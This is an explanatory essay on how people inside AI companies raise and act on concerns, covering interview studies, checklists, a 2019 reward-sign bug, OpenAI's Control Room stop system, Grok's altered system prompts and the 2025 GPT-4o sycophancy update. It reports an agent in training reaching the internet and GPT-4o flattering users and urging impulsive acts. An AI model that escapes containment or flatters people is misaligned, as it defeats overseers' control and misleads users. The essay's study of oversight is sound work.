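For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They report that senior managers set launch dates with investors in mind, and product managers decided how their teams spent the time until then. The product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff but had little time to act on their advice. They often asked for advice only after they had trained a model and were preparing to release it.

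Late in a project, even a small mistake can take a lot of work to fix. In the medical chatbot example, the team could have changed the data filter in minutes if a colleague had questioned it the day it was added, but a week before release they would also have had to retrain and retest the model. Teams that leave peer checks until the end of a project therefore find problems when they have the most reason to overlook them.

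Ali and colleagues' interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage. The 2026 review reports some progress in this area, with recent studies describing teams that consider bias while still defining the problem. But practitioners in other studies from 2024 and 2025 said they had time only for surface-level checks.

Performance targets also work against people who object, even when they get a hearing. Many technology companies judge their teams on a few measures, such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depend on the results. A former intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw anyone produce such evidence, and without it the company carried on as before.

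The pressure is sometimes reasonable. One engineer told Madaio and colleagues that his company's competitors released something every week, and that it would go out of business if it spent three years on a product. Deng and colleagues find that start-ups have the most trouble making room for responsible AI work, even when their staff think it is important, because the companies are struggling to survive.

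Outside pressure can change managers' priorities. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Deng and colleagues report that regulation can have a similar effect even before it comes into force, because it gives managers a business reason to pay for the work. Customers who ask for more transparent systems can also give managers such a reason.

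### Whose job it is, and whom to tell

An interviewee in Rakova and colleagues' study said that attempts to raise algorithmic fairness at work were met with the question "Whose job is this?" Appointing ethics specialists only partly resolves this. Some ethics staff who spoke to Ali and colleagues described product teams that treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all the work, even when only the product team understood the model.

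This account comes only from the ethics staff, and the product teams may simply have been busy. Still, it is consistent with the concern that appointing an expert makes everyone else less willing to step in.

A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never consulted its fairness team and that small teams could not keep auditing every product. He was probably right about auditing, which is a good reason for product teams to check one another's work. But he also said the company was so well managed that ethical problems rarely surfaced, even though academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias.

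Rakova and colleagues found in interviews that escalating concerns to management was an emerging practice that most organisations had not yet adopted. One data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical concerns, but found it hard to get his or her managers and the team to communicate. Other interviewees said that people listened to them because they were senior, an advantage that junior staff, who often work closest to the data, don't have.

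Where companies had no established way to raise concerns, staff had to create their own. Ali and colleagues call these people "ethics entrepreneurs" because they lacked the authority to require changes and had to rely on persuasion and personal contacts. One would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure the right people were in the room when he presented his results. This can work, but reorganisations break up the relationships it relies on; one former intern had three bosses in three months.

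The gap also exists outside technology companies. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Stanford University and staff of the luxury-goods group LVMH assessed a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. Legal, risk, strategy and engineering staff in different units shared the oversight of AI, and high-risk projects often had no single escalation path. Practice seemed more consistent where someone was explicitly responsible for documentation, review or monitoring. The assessment relied on interviews, written answers and documents, without access to code or system data, so it is better evidence of how the company divides its work than of how safe its systems are.

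Some practitioners want more than a way to escalate concerns. At a machine learning conference, Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings and asked 13 small groups to redesign an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels to have the power to veto a system, from individual employees to oversight committees, investors and board members. They also wanted a decision to stop to take priority over every other consideration.

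That last condition would make these real vetoes rather than advice, but as is usual with vetoes, nobody may be responsible for the harm a delay causes. The workshop participants were already interested in responsible AI, and they didn't have to run the company they had designed.

### The personal cost of objecting

Many of these practitioners thought that speaking up carried considerable personal risk, so they may not have had a duty to do it if that duty applies only where the risk is small. One of Madaio and colleagues' participants felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no point at which anyone was supposed to raise a concern. Another was in a room full of junior designers when senior staff told them to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, and thought this was easy for a senior person to say.

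A man who had started the AI ethics work at his company told Ali and colleagues that he left because of this pressure. He expected that if a problem emerged close to a launch, he would be the one who saw it and had to blow the whistle, without any protection. He also said that ethics staff often had to tell a team to abandon a release even though they weren't senior enough to make that decision.

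Some interviewees from marginalised backgrounds felt obliged to speak up because they had experienced discrimination themselves, and they thought they met more hostility than others did when they spoke up. If that is common, a company that relies on volunteers to raise objections will tend to hear from the people who risk the most by objecting.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 of them about ethical concerns with software they had worked on. Most were experienced programmers, and the software was of many kinds, not just AI. Financial insecurity, insecure immigration status, workplace culture and company incentives all limited what they could do about their concerns.

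What happened to a concern also depended on what it was about. One engineer found an error in simulations used for the safety of construction cranes. After several well-publicised crane accidents, the company welcomed the report, investigated and traced the error to a data-entry mistake. Another suggested making a virtual-reality product usable with one hand, and was told that nobody had asked for it. A third, who worked for a payday lender, objected to the business itself. He thought raising this was pointless because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

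Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve when they called more of the company's goals into question. Peer oversight is therefore likely to work best on problems that the company would also regard as mistakes. For example, a colleague can help fix a faulty simulation but has no power to change what the company sells.

Widder and colleagues' survey can't show how common concerns are among developers, because respondents chose to take part because they had concerns. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers, carried out for researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project they had worked on at their current company. This suggests that such concerns are not unusual, although regretting a project is not the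 same as noticing a defect in time.

It is harder to know how often people keep quiet. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. The people with the most to fear may be missing from such studies, while those with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and researchers can't tell from interviews which effect is larger.

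Responsible AI (RAI) work remains insecure even where companies have created official jobs for it. Deng and colleagues report that many RAI teams are severely understaffed, that roles in design, user research and policy are often fragile, and that people burn out from working beyond their formal jobs. Some companies have since closed whole specialist teams. In several studies, practitioners said that colleagues avoided RAI work and chose projects with better resources. Under these conditions, a company can lose the people most willing to object even if it punishes no one.

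### Checklists as cover

Madaio and colleagues wanted to know whether a checklist could make objecting less personal. They interviewed 14 practitioners, drafted a fairness checklist, and revised it over two rounds of workshops. The checklist covers an AI system from the first idea to changes after release. One item requires the team to examine its plans for possible harm to different groups of people, so a person who asks about such harm is only following the process.

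One participant wanted everyone to have a "big red button" to stop a release, without becoming known as the person who stops releases. Another described how this had worked for making products accessible to disabled people. Teams had at first refused to delay a release over accessibility problems. Once the company had an accessibility checklist, a single person could ask for a review, and teams now did delay releases.

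Research on surgery gives the idea some support. Madaio and colleagues cite studies in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen. But surgeons at first refused to use the checklists, and airline pilots skipped items on theirs that they thought were redundant. Madaio and colleagues had not yet tested their own checklist with working teams, so they mostly report what practitioners hoped it would do.

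In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how practitioners adapt checklists to their own work. According to Deng and colleagues' summary of the results, data scientists and product managers rewrote items and fitted them into their existing tools. In earlier studies, practitioners had rarely made fairness checklists part of their daily work. Greater use is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the teams caught more problems.

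People using a checklist may tick the boxes without thinking. Some of Madaio and colleagues' participants had seen this with security checklists, and one warned that any item with a numerical target would be easy to game. The fairness checklist therefore has no pass marks, but this creates a difficulty because engineers often want them. When one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked him whether the threshold was 80 or 85 per cent, and he had no clear answer.

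Deng and colleagues see the same risk in whole companies. They warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator but change little about its products. They compare this with American employers' response to anti-discrimination law, where courts treated the existence of procedures as evidence that a company had been careful. The nurses' double-checks are a smaller example, since they were nearly always done but hardly ever independent.

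People can also complete a check in good faith without understanding it. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners lacked expertise or training in more than 120 of the studies, even when their job was responsible AI work. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair. A second reviewer with the same gap in knowledge would probably have approved the result.

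### Seeing what other teams do

Checks between teams were the most likely to have caught the chatbot's defect, but they require people to know what other teams are doing, and often people don't. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies about their employers' AI ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. Six people are too few to show how common this is, but an ethics team would need these managers' cooperation.

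At the multinational that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied, head office had issued a charter of AI principles and left the business units to work out how to follow it. Some units evaluated fairness as well as performance, while others evaluated only performance. When something went wrong after release, a unit might deal with it internally without telling the rest of the company. Units shared lessons inconsistently, if at all, and head office had a limited view of the combined risk.

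More than half of the company's AI systems had been joint projects between the centre and the units, so if one unit discovers a fault in a shared system and tells nobody, the others may go on using it. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recommend that the company put visibility ahead of control, so that it at least knows where its units use AI, how they evaluate it and who evaluates it. They also suggest that units review one another's work, though the study did not test whether this helped. Such peer review was only beginning to appear in organisations and had no common standards.

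The problem is worse when the work crosses company boundaries. The firm that trains a general-purpose model may have no access to data about the people who eventually use it, and a firm that builds a product on the model may know little about how it was made. Deng and colleagues cite the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see its suppliers' decisions. Even a well-run internal review will miss a fault beyond that point.

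Many data annotators, the workers who label examples for a model to learn from, work for outside vendors under tight deadlines. They handle the data directly, so they may be the first to notice that their instructions will produce a biased model. But according to Deng and colleagues, they have few ways to raise such a concern, and what they notice rarely reaches the people who decide how to build the system.

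## Stopping a run and approving a change: a 2019 training error and Grok in 2025

At OpenAI in 2019, a language model in training began to continue every passage, however innocent, with sexually explicit text. The data annotators judging its output had no way to stop the training. The researchers who could have stopped it were asleep and found out only when it had finished. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe the accident in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

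### How a reversed sign kept the text fluent

The researchers wanted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. The method had three steps.

1. GPT-2 wrote four continuations of a passage, and a paid labeller picked the most positive one.
2. The researchers used thousands of these choices to train a second model, which predicts what people would pick. This reward model gives each continuation $y$ of a passage $x$ a score, called the reward, $r(x,y)$.
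3. A training program adjusted GPT-2 over two million attempts so that its continuations earned higher scores.

A language model that pursues the reward alone drifts into strings of words that score well and mean nothing. Ziegler and colleagues showed this with an automatic scorer in place of people, and one result contained the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" To prevent it, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

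$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes the continuation, $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original GPT-2 would have written it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Gibberish is very unlikely under the original model, so a model that starts to produce it receives a large penalty. The logarithm's average over everything the model in training writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the two models have drifted apart, so researchers call this the KL penalty.

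The bug came from a refactor, a rewrite that isn't meant to change what the code does, and it flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. They don't print the faulty formula. Reversing each term once would reward the model for drifting into gibberish, but their description makes sense if the bug reversed the whole of $R$ and also the penalty inside it. The two reversals of the penalty then cancel out, leaving only the reward reversed.

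The invented figures below show the effect. "Penalty" means $\beta$ times the logarithm.

| Continuation | Reward | Penalty | Correct score (reward − penalty) | Whole score reversed (−reward + penalty) | With the bug (−reward − penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit sentence | −3 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 5 | −6 | 6 | −4 |

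With the correct score, the cheerful sentence ranks first. If the whole score is reversed, gibberish ranks first, and anyone who glances at the output will see something has broken. With the bug, the explicit sentence ranks first because the model still loses points for bad English.

The content was explicit, not just gloomy, because the labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. The reward model therefore gave such text its lowest scores, and the bug turned these into the highest, resulting in what Ziegler and colleagues called "maximally bad output".

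### What the labellers could do about it

The labellers were mostly freelancers working through Scale AI, a company that supplies human judgements for training data. OpenAI's program sent Scale a passage with four continuations, numbered 0 to 3, and Scale returned the number of the best one. A labeller who found all four obscene still had to choose one. An earlier version of the system had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and the faulty run may have used that version, since the description of the accident mentions ratings. A low rating wouldn't have helped either, because the bug rewarded the model for low-rated text.

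Careful labelling could have made things worse. In some of the experiments, labellers kept judging new output during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model on those judgments 19 times. Given four explicit continuations, a conscientious labeller would pick the least offensive. The reward model would learn to score that kind of text higher, and the reversed sign would push GPT-2 towards text like the other three.

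In those experiments the program paused whenever it ran short of labels, so the labellers could in principle have halted a run if they had all refused to work. They probably didn't know that, and one person refusing would have achieved nothing. Scale also removed freelancers who did badly on test questions, which gave the labellers a reason to keep answering.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that something like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented the accident by giving any labeller the authority to stop the training. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem can pull a cord, without asking permission, to call the team leader. The line stops unless they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station.

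False alarms are the obvious difficulty. Labellers agreed on the most positive of four continuations only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Most of those disagreements must have been matters of taste, and it is easy to notice that every continuation is pornographic. But a large workforce will make some mistakes. If 200 labellers each had a 0.5 per cent chance of pulling the cord by mistake on a given night, there would be at least one false alarm on 63 per cent of nights.

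Toyota's arrangement handles this fairly well, because most pulls of the cord lead to a quick check rather than a long stoppage. A training run is also easier to restart than a factory, because researchers can save the model and resume from that point. The labellers would need some protection too, since a freelancer who expects to lose work after a false alarm will probably keep labelling instead of reporting a problem.

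Besides having someone on call, the team could have used an automatic check. To measure progress, the researchers also had labellers compare two continuations from the original GPT-2 with two from the version in training. In a run that had gone this badly wrong, the original should have won almost every time. A program that halted training when the new version started losing heavily could have caught the fault while everyone was asleep, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

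### Thirty-five seconds after a decision

OpenAI can now stop a model much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site, explains how a stop takes effect:

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or order a stop.
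2. For a stop, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay can reach 35 seconds because the permission check uses a temporary copy of the records, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again, so the work stops by default, as on Toyota's line. According to 凤凰网, the system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to others.

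The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program has decided to stop the job. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September, before OpenAI announced the system, in which an AI agent in training reached the internet. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

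Control Room looks like a good remedy for the failed automatic stop, though it would not have shortened the first 12 minutes. How much of the remaining time it would have saved depends on how long the staff spent deciding what to do. In 2019, it could have helped only if a monitor had noticed the explicit text or a labeller had been able to order a stop.

OpenAI's rules on who must act have also changed quickly. In August 2026 the company aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of a concern emerging, and it expected its teams to pause the affected work after a likely breach of an important security boundary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that call for a structured written argument about risk before any advanced training run continues.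 A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

In the September incident, someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes, which would presumably have satisfied that rule, but the run still continued for hours. A stricter rule would pause the run unless a named person gives a reason for letting it continue.

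The guidelines also let more than one person refuse a run. Before a run starts or continues, a colleague looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI was reportedly still putting these measures in place.

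This is a stronger form of peer oversight than most of the practitioners in the interview studies described. But the colleague who writes the dissent can only advise, and the senior people who hold the vetoes mostly see what others report to them. A veto before the run would have been useless in the 2019 accident, because nothing looked wrong until the output changed, and the people reading the output were the most junior ones involved.

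### Who changed Grok's instructions

In the OpenAI accident, people saw a fault and couldn't stop it. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, staff twice changed a chatbot already in public use without getting the approval that would have given someone a chance to object.

Grok is a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Like other chatbots, it works from a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company adds to each conversation and users don't normally see. An employee who edits the prompt can change Grok's behaviour for everyone within minutes, without retraining it, so having a second person review each edit is an obvious precaution.

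In February 2025 users got Grok to reveal its instructions and found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without getting confirmation from anyone at the company. xAI removed the line. On this account, one person acting alone could change the instructions of a widely used product, and the company learned of the problem from its users.

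The next change came less than three months later. Gizmodo quotes xAI as saying that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people who had asked about something else. xAI said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said in a statement the next day that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

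xAI did not name the person or explain how they got round the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. These gaps matter for anyone trying to learn from the case. If a junior employee found a loophole, closing the loophole might be enough. If someone senior had special access, or told a colleague to skip the review, a technical fix would do little, because that person could probably get the fix removed. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given the same explanation, an unauthorised change, for the February incident.

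The company announced three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. IT-Online reported that the public would be able to review and comment on every change there. The company would also add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and deal with problems that automated systems missed.

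### Whether the remedies held

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised a few days later and gave a different cause from the one in May. It said an update to code that feeds into the X version of Grok had restored discarded instructions. These included directions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause.

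A day or two earlier, xAI had also added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them well. It deleted the line on 8 July. Journalists reported on the line at the time, but xAI later blamed the old instructions.

| Remedy announced in May | How it fared in July |
|---|---|
| Publish the prompts | Outsiders could read the new line about politically incorrect claims, but only once it was in use |
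| No change to the prompt without review | xAI reported no bypass this time; the old instructions came back through a change to other code |
| Monitor answers around the clock | The faulty update was active for about 16 hours |

Publishing the prompts let people outside the company see what xAI had told Grok. In February, they had learned this only by getting the chatbot to reveal it. But the public can't approve or reject a change, so publishing a prompt is not the same as review by a second person. Publication also covers only what the company puts in the published file, and the old instructions reached Grok by another route.

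No public evidence shows that anyone bypassed the extra checks in July, so they may have been followed. If they were, they weren't enough, because a check on one file does not protect a product whose behaviour also depends on other code. The company seems to have wanted the line about politically incorrect claims, and a reviewer would probably have approved it. The developers Widder and colleagues interviewed had run into the same limit of peer review.

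The monitoring performed worst, because Grok's posts were public and easy to recognise as harmful, yet the update stayed active for most of a day. Part of that time was overnight in California, when a round-the-clock team should have been most useful. By xAI's account, it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once, but several hours still passed before the problem was stopped, as in OpenAI's September incident.

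### Two results for the same checklist

There are few controlled studies of AI teams, and the nearest large body of evidence comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items and three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The pauses give a nurse who has a doubt a set time to raise it.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Many other hospitals adopted checklists, and Britain and Canada made them compulsory, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same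 kind of comparison across a whole province.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Number before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,360 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

*Surgical checklists* cites falls of 47 per cent in deaths and 36 per cent in complications at the eight hospitals. In Ontario, neither deaths nor complications changed enough to rule out chance. The Ontario study was large enough to detect a big effect. Its odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so it is very unlikely that deaths there fell by about half.

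One explanation is that the two groups of hospitals used the same checklist differently. The eight hospitals chose to take part, and local teams introduced the checklist and trained the staff. Even so, the share of operations in which staff completed all six safety steps that the researchers tracked rose from 34 per cent to only 57 per cent. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and nearly all reported almost perfect compliance. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape said the most likely reason for the disappointing result was that staff had not really used the checklist. The nurses' double-checks of medicines had the same weakness.

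Differences between the patients and the studies probably account for some of the gap too. Ontario's hospitals already had a low death rate, which left less to improve. In the four richer hospitals of the first study, the death rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Neither study was a randomised trial, and staff in the eight hospitals may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching them. The first study probably overstated the checklist's benefit, and Ontario's may understate what a team can gain by using it seriously.

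Later research is similarly mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 patients in which hospitals combined the checklist with team training and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, but the death rate hardly changed (0.9 per cent before, 1 per cent after). In a British study of 965 orthopaedic patients, complications fell from 8.5 to 7.6 per cent, a drop that could also be due to chance.

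Staff also skip the checklist when they are rushed. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that, in emergency operations at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, staff did not fill in the checklist 38 per cent of the time and paused before the first cut only 67 per cent of the time. An AI company close to a launch date faces milder pressure of the same kind. If it gives its labellers a stop button, it should expect little from it until they have practised using it and have seen someone respond.

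### What reviewers notice

Most software companies routinely review code changes. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed staff at Microsoft and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Programmers most often said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects. But only 14 per cent of the comments were about defects, while 29 per cent suggested improvements such as clearer or tidier code.

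The defects reviewers found were mostly small errors of logic. They found fewer deep problems because they often struggled to understand the change and the reasons for it. They did better when they already knew the code. Review can still be worthwhile despite the low percentage, because the study counted comments, and one comment about a serious defect can matter more than fifty about tidiness. Review also spreads knowledge of the code around the team, so someone is more likely to recognise a fault later.

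These findings suggest that review was more likely to catch some of the two companies' errors than others. Reviewers do find small logic errors like a reversed sign, although they may look only briefly at a change presented as a tidy-up. Ziegler and colleagues don't say whether anyone reviewed theirs. A reviewer would easily have seen what was wrong with Grok's May instructions, which is presumably why someone avoided the review. The July fault was harder to spot. An update elsewhere had revived old, harmful instructions, so a reviewer who read only the new lines might have seen nothing objectionable.

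In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied whether code review was associated with fewer faults in finished software in the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK. Coverage was the share of changes that were reviewed, and participation was how seriously people took part. Participation was low when people approved their own changes, when nobody discussed a change, or when approval came too fast for anyone to have read the code properly.

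Low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five. The study can't prove that poor review caused the defects, because programmers may review a component badly for the same reasons they write it badly, such as a lack of time. Some components with high coverage also had many defects. The results may not apply to AI companies, since none of the projects was an AI product and AI agents now write much of the code that people at those companies review. Still, xAI's promise in May 2025 that nobody would change the prompt without a review was about coverage, so the company could keep it even if reviewers approved each change within seconds and caught very little.

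## Concerns raised and overruled: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A reviewer can also report a problem without changing the outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. By OpenAI's account, nobody had bypassed a review, and some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt wrong. The company considered their doubts and launched the update anyway.

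### Five days of flattery

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes sycophancy in an AI model as agreeing too much with the user's point of view, even when that view is false, unethical or harmful. The article repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. One of its replies was "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's main account of the episode, the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

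GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

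The company published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week, saying that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison called this post "relatively thin", and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it "paper thin". The longer account of 2 May was still the company's description of its own mistake, but Willison (2025) was much happier with it and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage.

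### Improvements that added up to a fault

To update a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers, then adjusts it so that its answers earn higher rewards, as in the 2019 experiments with GPT-2. The reward now combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, and OpenAI chooses how much weight each gets. Staff test many small changes separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model before launch.

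The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of the user, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably favoured flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

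Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 3 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 1.25 points. The frank answer still leads by 1.75 points after any one change and by 0.5 after any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.75, and training pushes the model towards it. Testers who tried each change separately would not have seen this reversal. To catch it, someone had to test the combined model specifically for sycophancy.

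### Good numbers and a bad feeling

OpenAI did examine the combined model, in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model seemed to experienced staff who spent time talking to it | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
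| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI then had to choose whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The account uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify who made the decision, how many testers had doubts, or whether any of them could argue their case to whoever was deciding.

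OpenAI had a clearer procedure for severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI admitted that its reviews of a model's general behaviour were less formal.

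The testers' objection was weak partly because they had not identified the fault. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers didn't explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A report that a model feels slightly off is hard to act on because it leaves out who might be harmed and what needs fixing.

OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The decision-makers therefore had good scores for what the company measured, and only the testers' impression that something else was wrong.

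The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this fault because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to get good ratings from users, whether or not its answers are good for them. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than they got.

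Finally, the testers could not block the launch because their spot checks were only advisory. OpenAI described its safety evaluations as blocking, although it used those for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Better protection from retaliation would help many of the practitioners in the interview studies, but it would probably have made no difference here because the testers had already spoken up.

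### Which doubts should stop a launch

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user tests look good. It also said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- give expert spot checks more weight in the final decision
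- let volunteers try some models before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy tests should help to catch the same fault if it returns. The commitment on qualitative signals matters more, because the next serious fault may be one that nobody has thought to measure. But OpenAI didn't specify how strong a doubt has to be to block a launch, or who decides, so the same managers could hear similar unease again and still launch.

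Developers have a good reason not to let every doubt block a launch. Suppose ten testers try each update and judge it independently. Each has a 50 per cent chance of objecting to a harmful update and a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a harmless one.

| Objections needed to block an update | Harmful updates blocked | Harmless updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9% | 65% |
| Two | 98.9% | 26% |
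| Three | 94.5% | 7% |

If one objection is enough to stop an update, the company blocks almost two-thirds of its harmless updates, including some that would have fixed faults in the version people are using. If it requires three objections, it avoids most of these false alarms and still stops nearly all the harmful updates. These figures are invented, and they are too optimistic if testers talk to one another first, since three objections may then be one person's opinion repeated. A company could get real figures by recording each tester's view before a launch and comparing it with how the update turned out.

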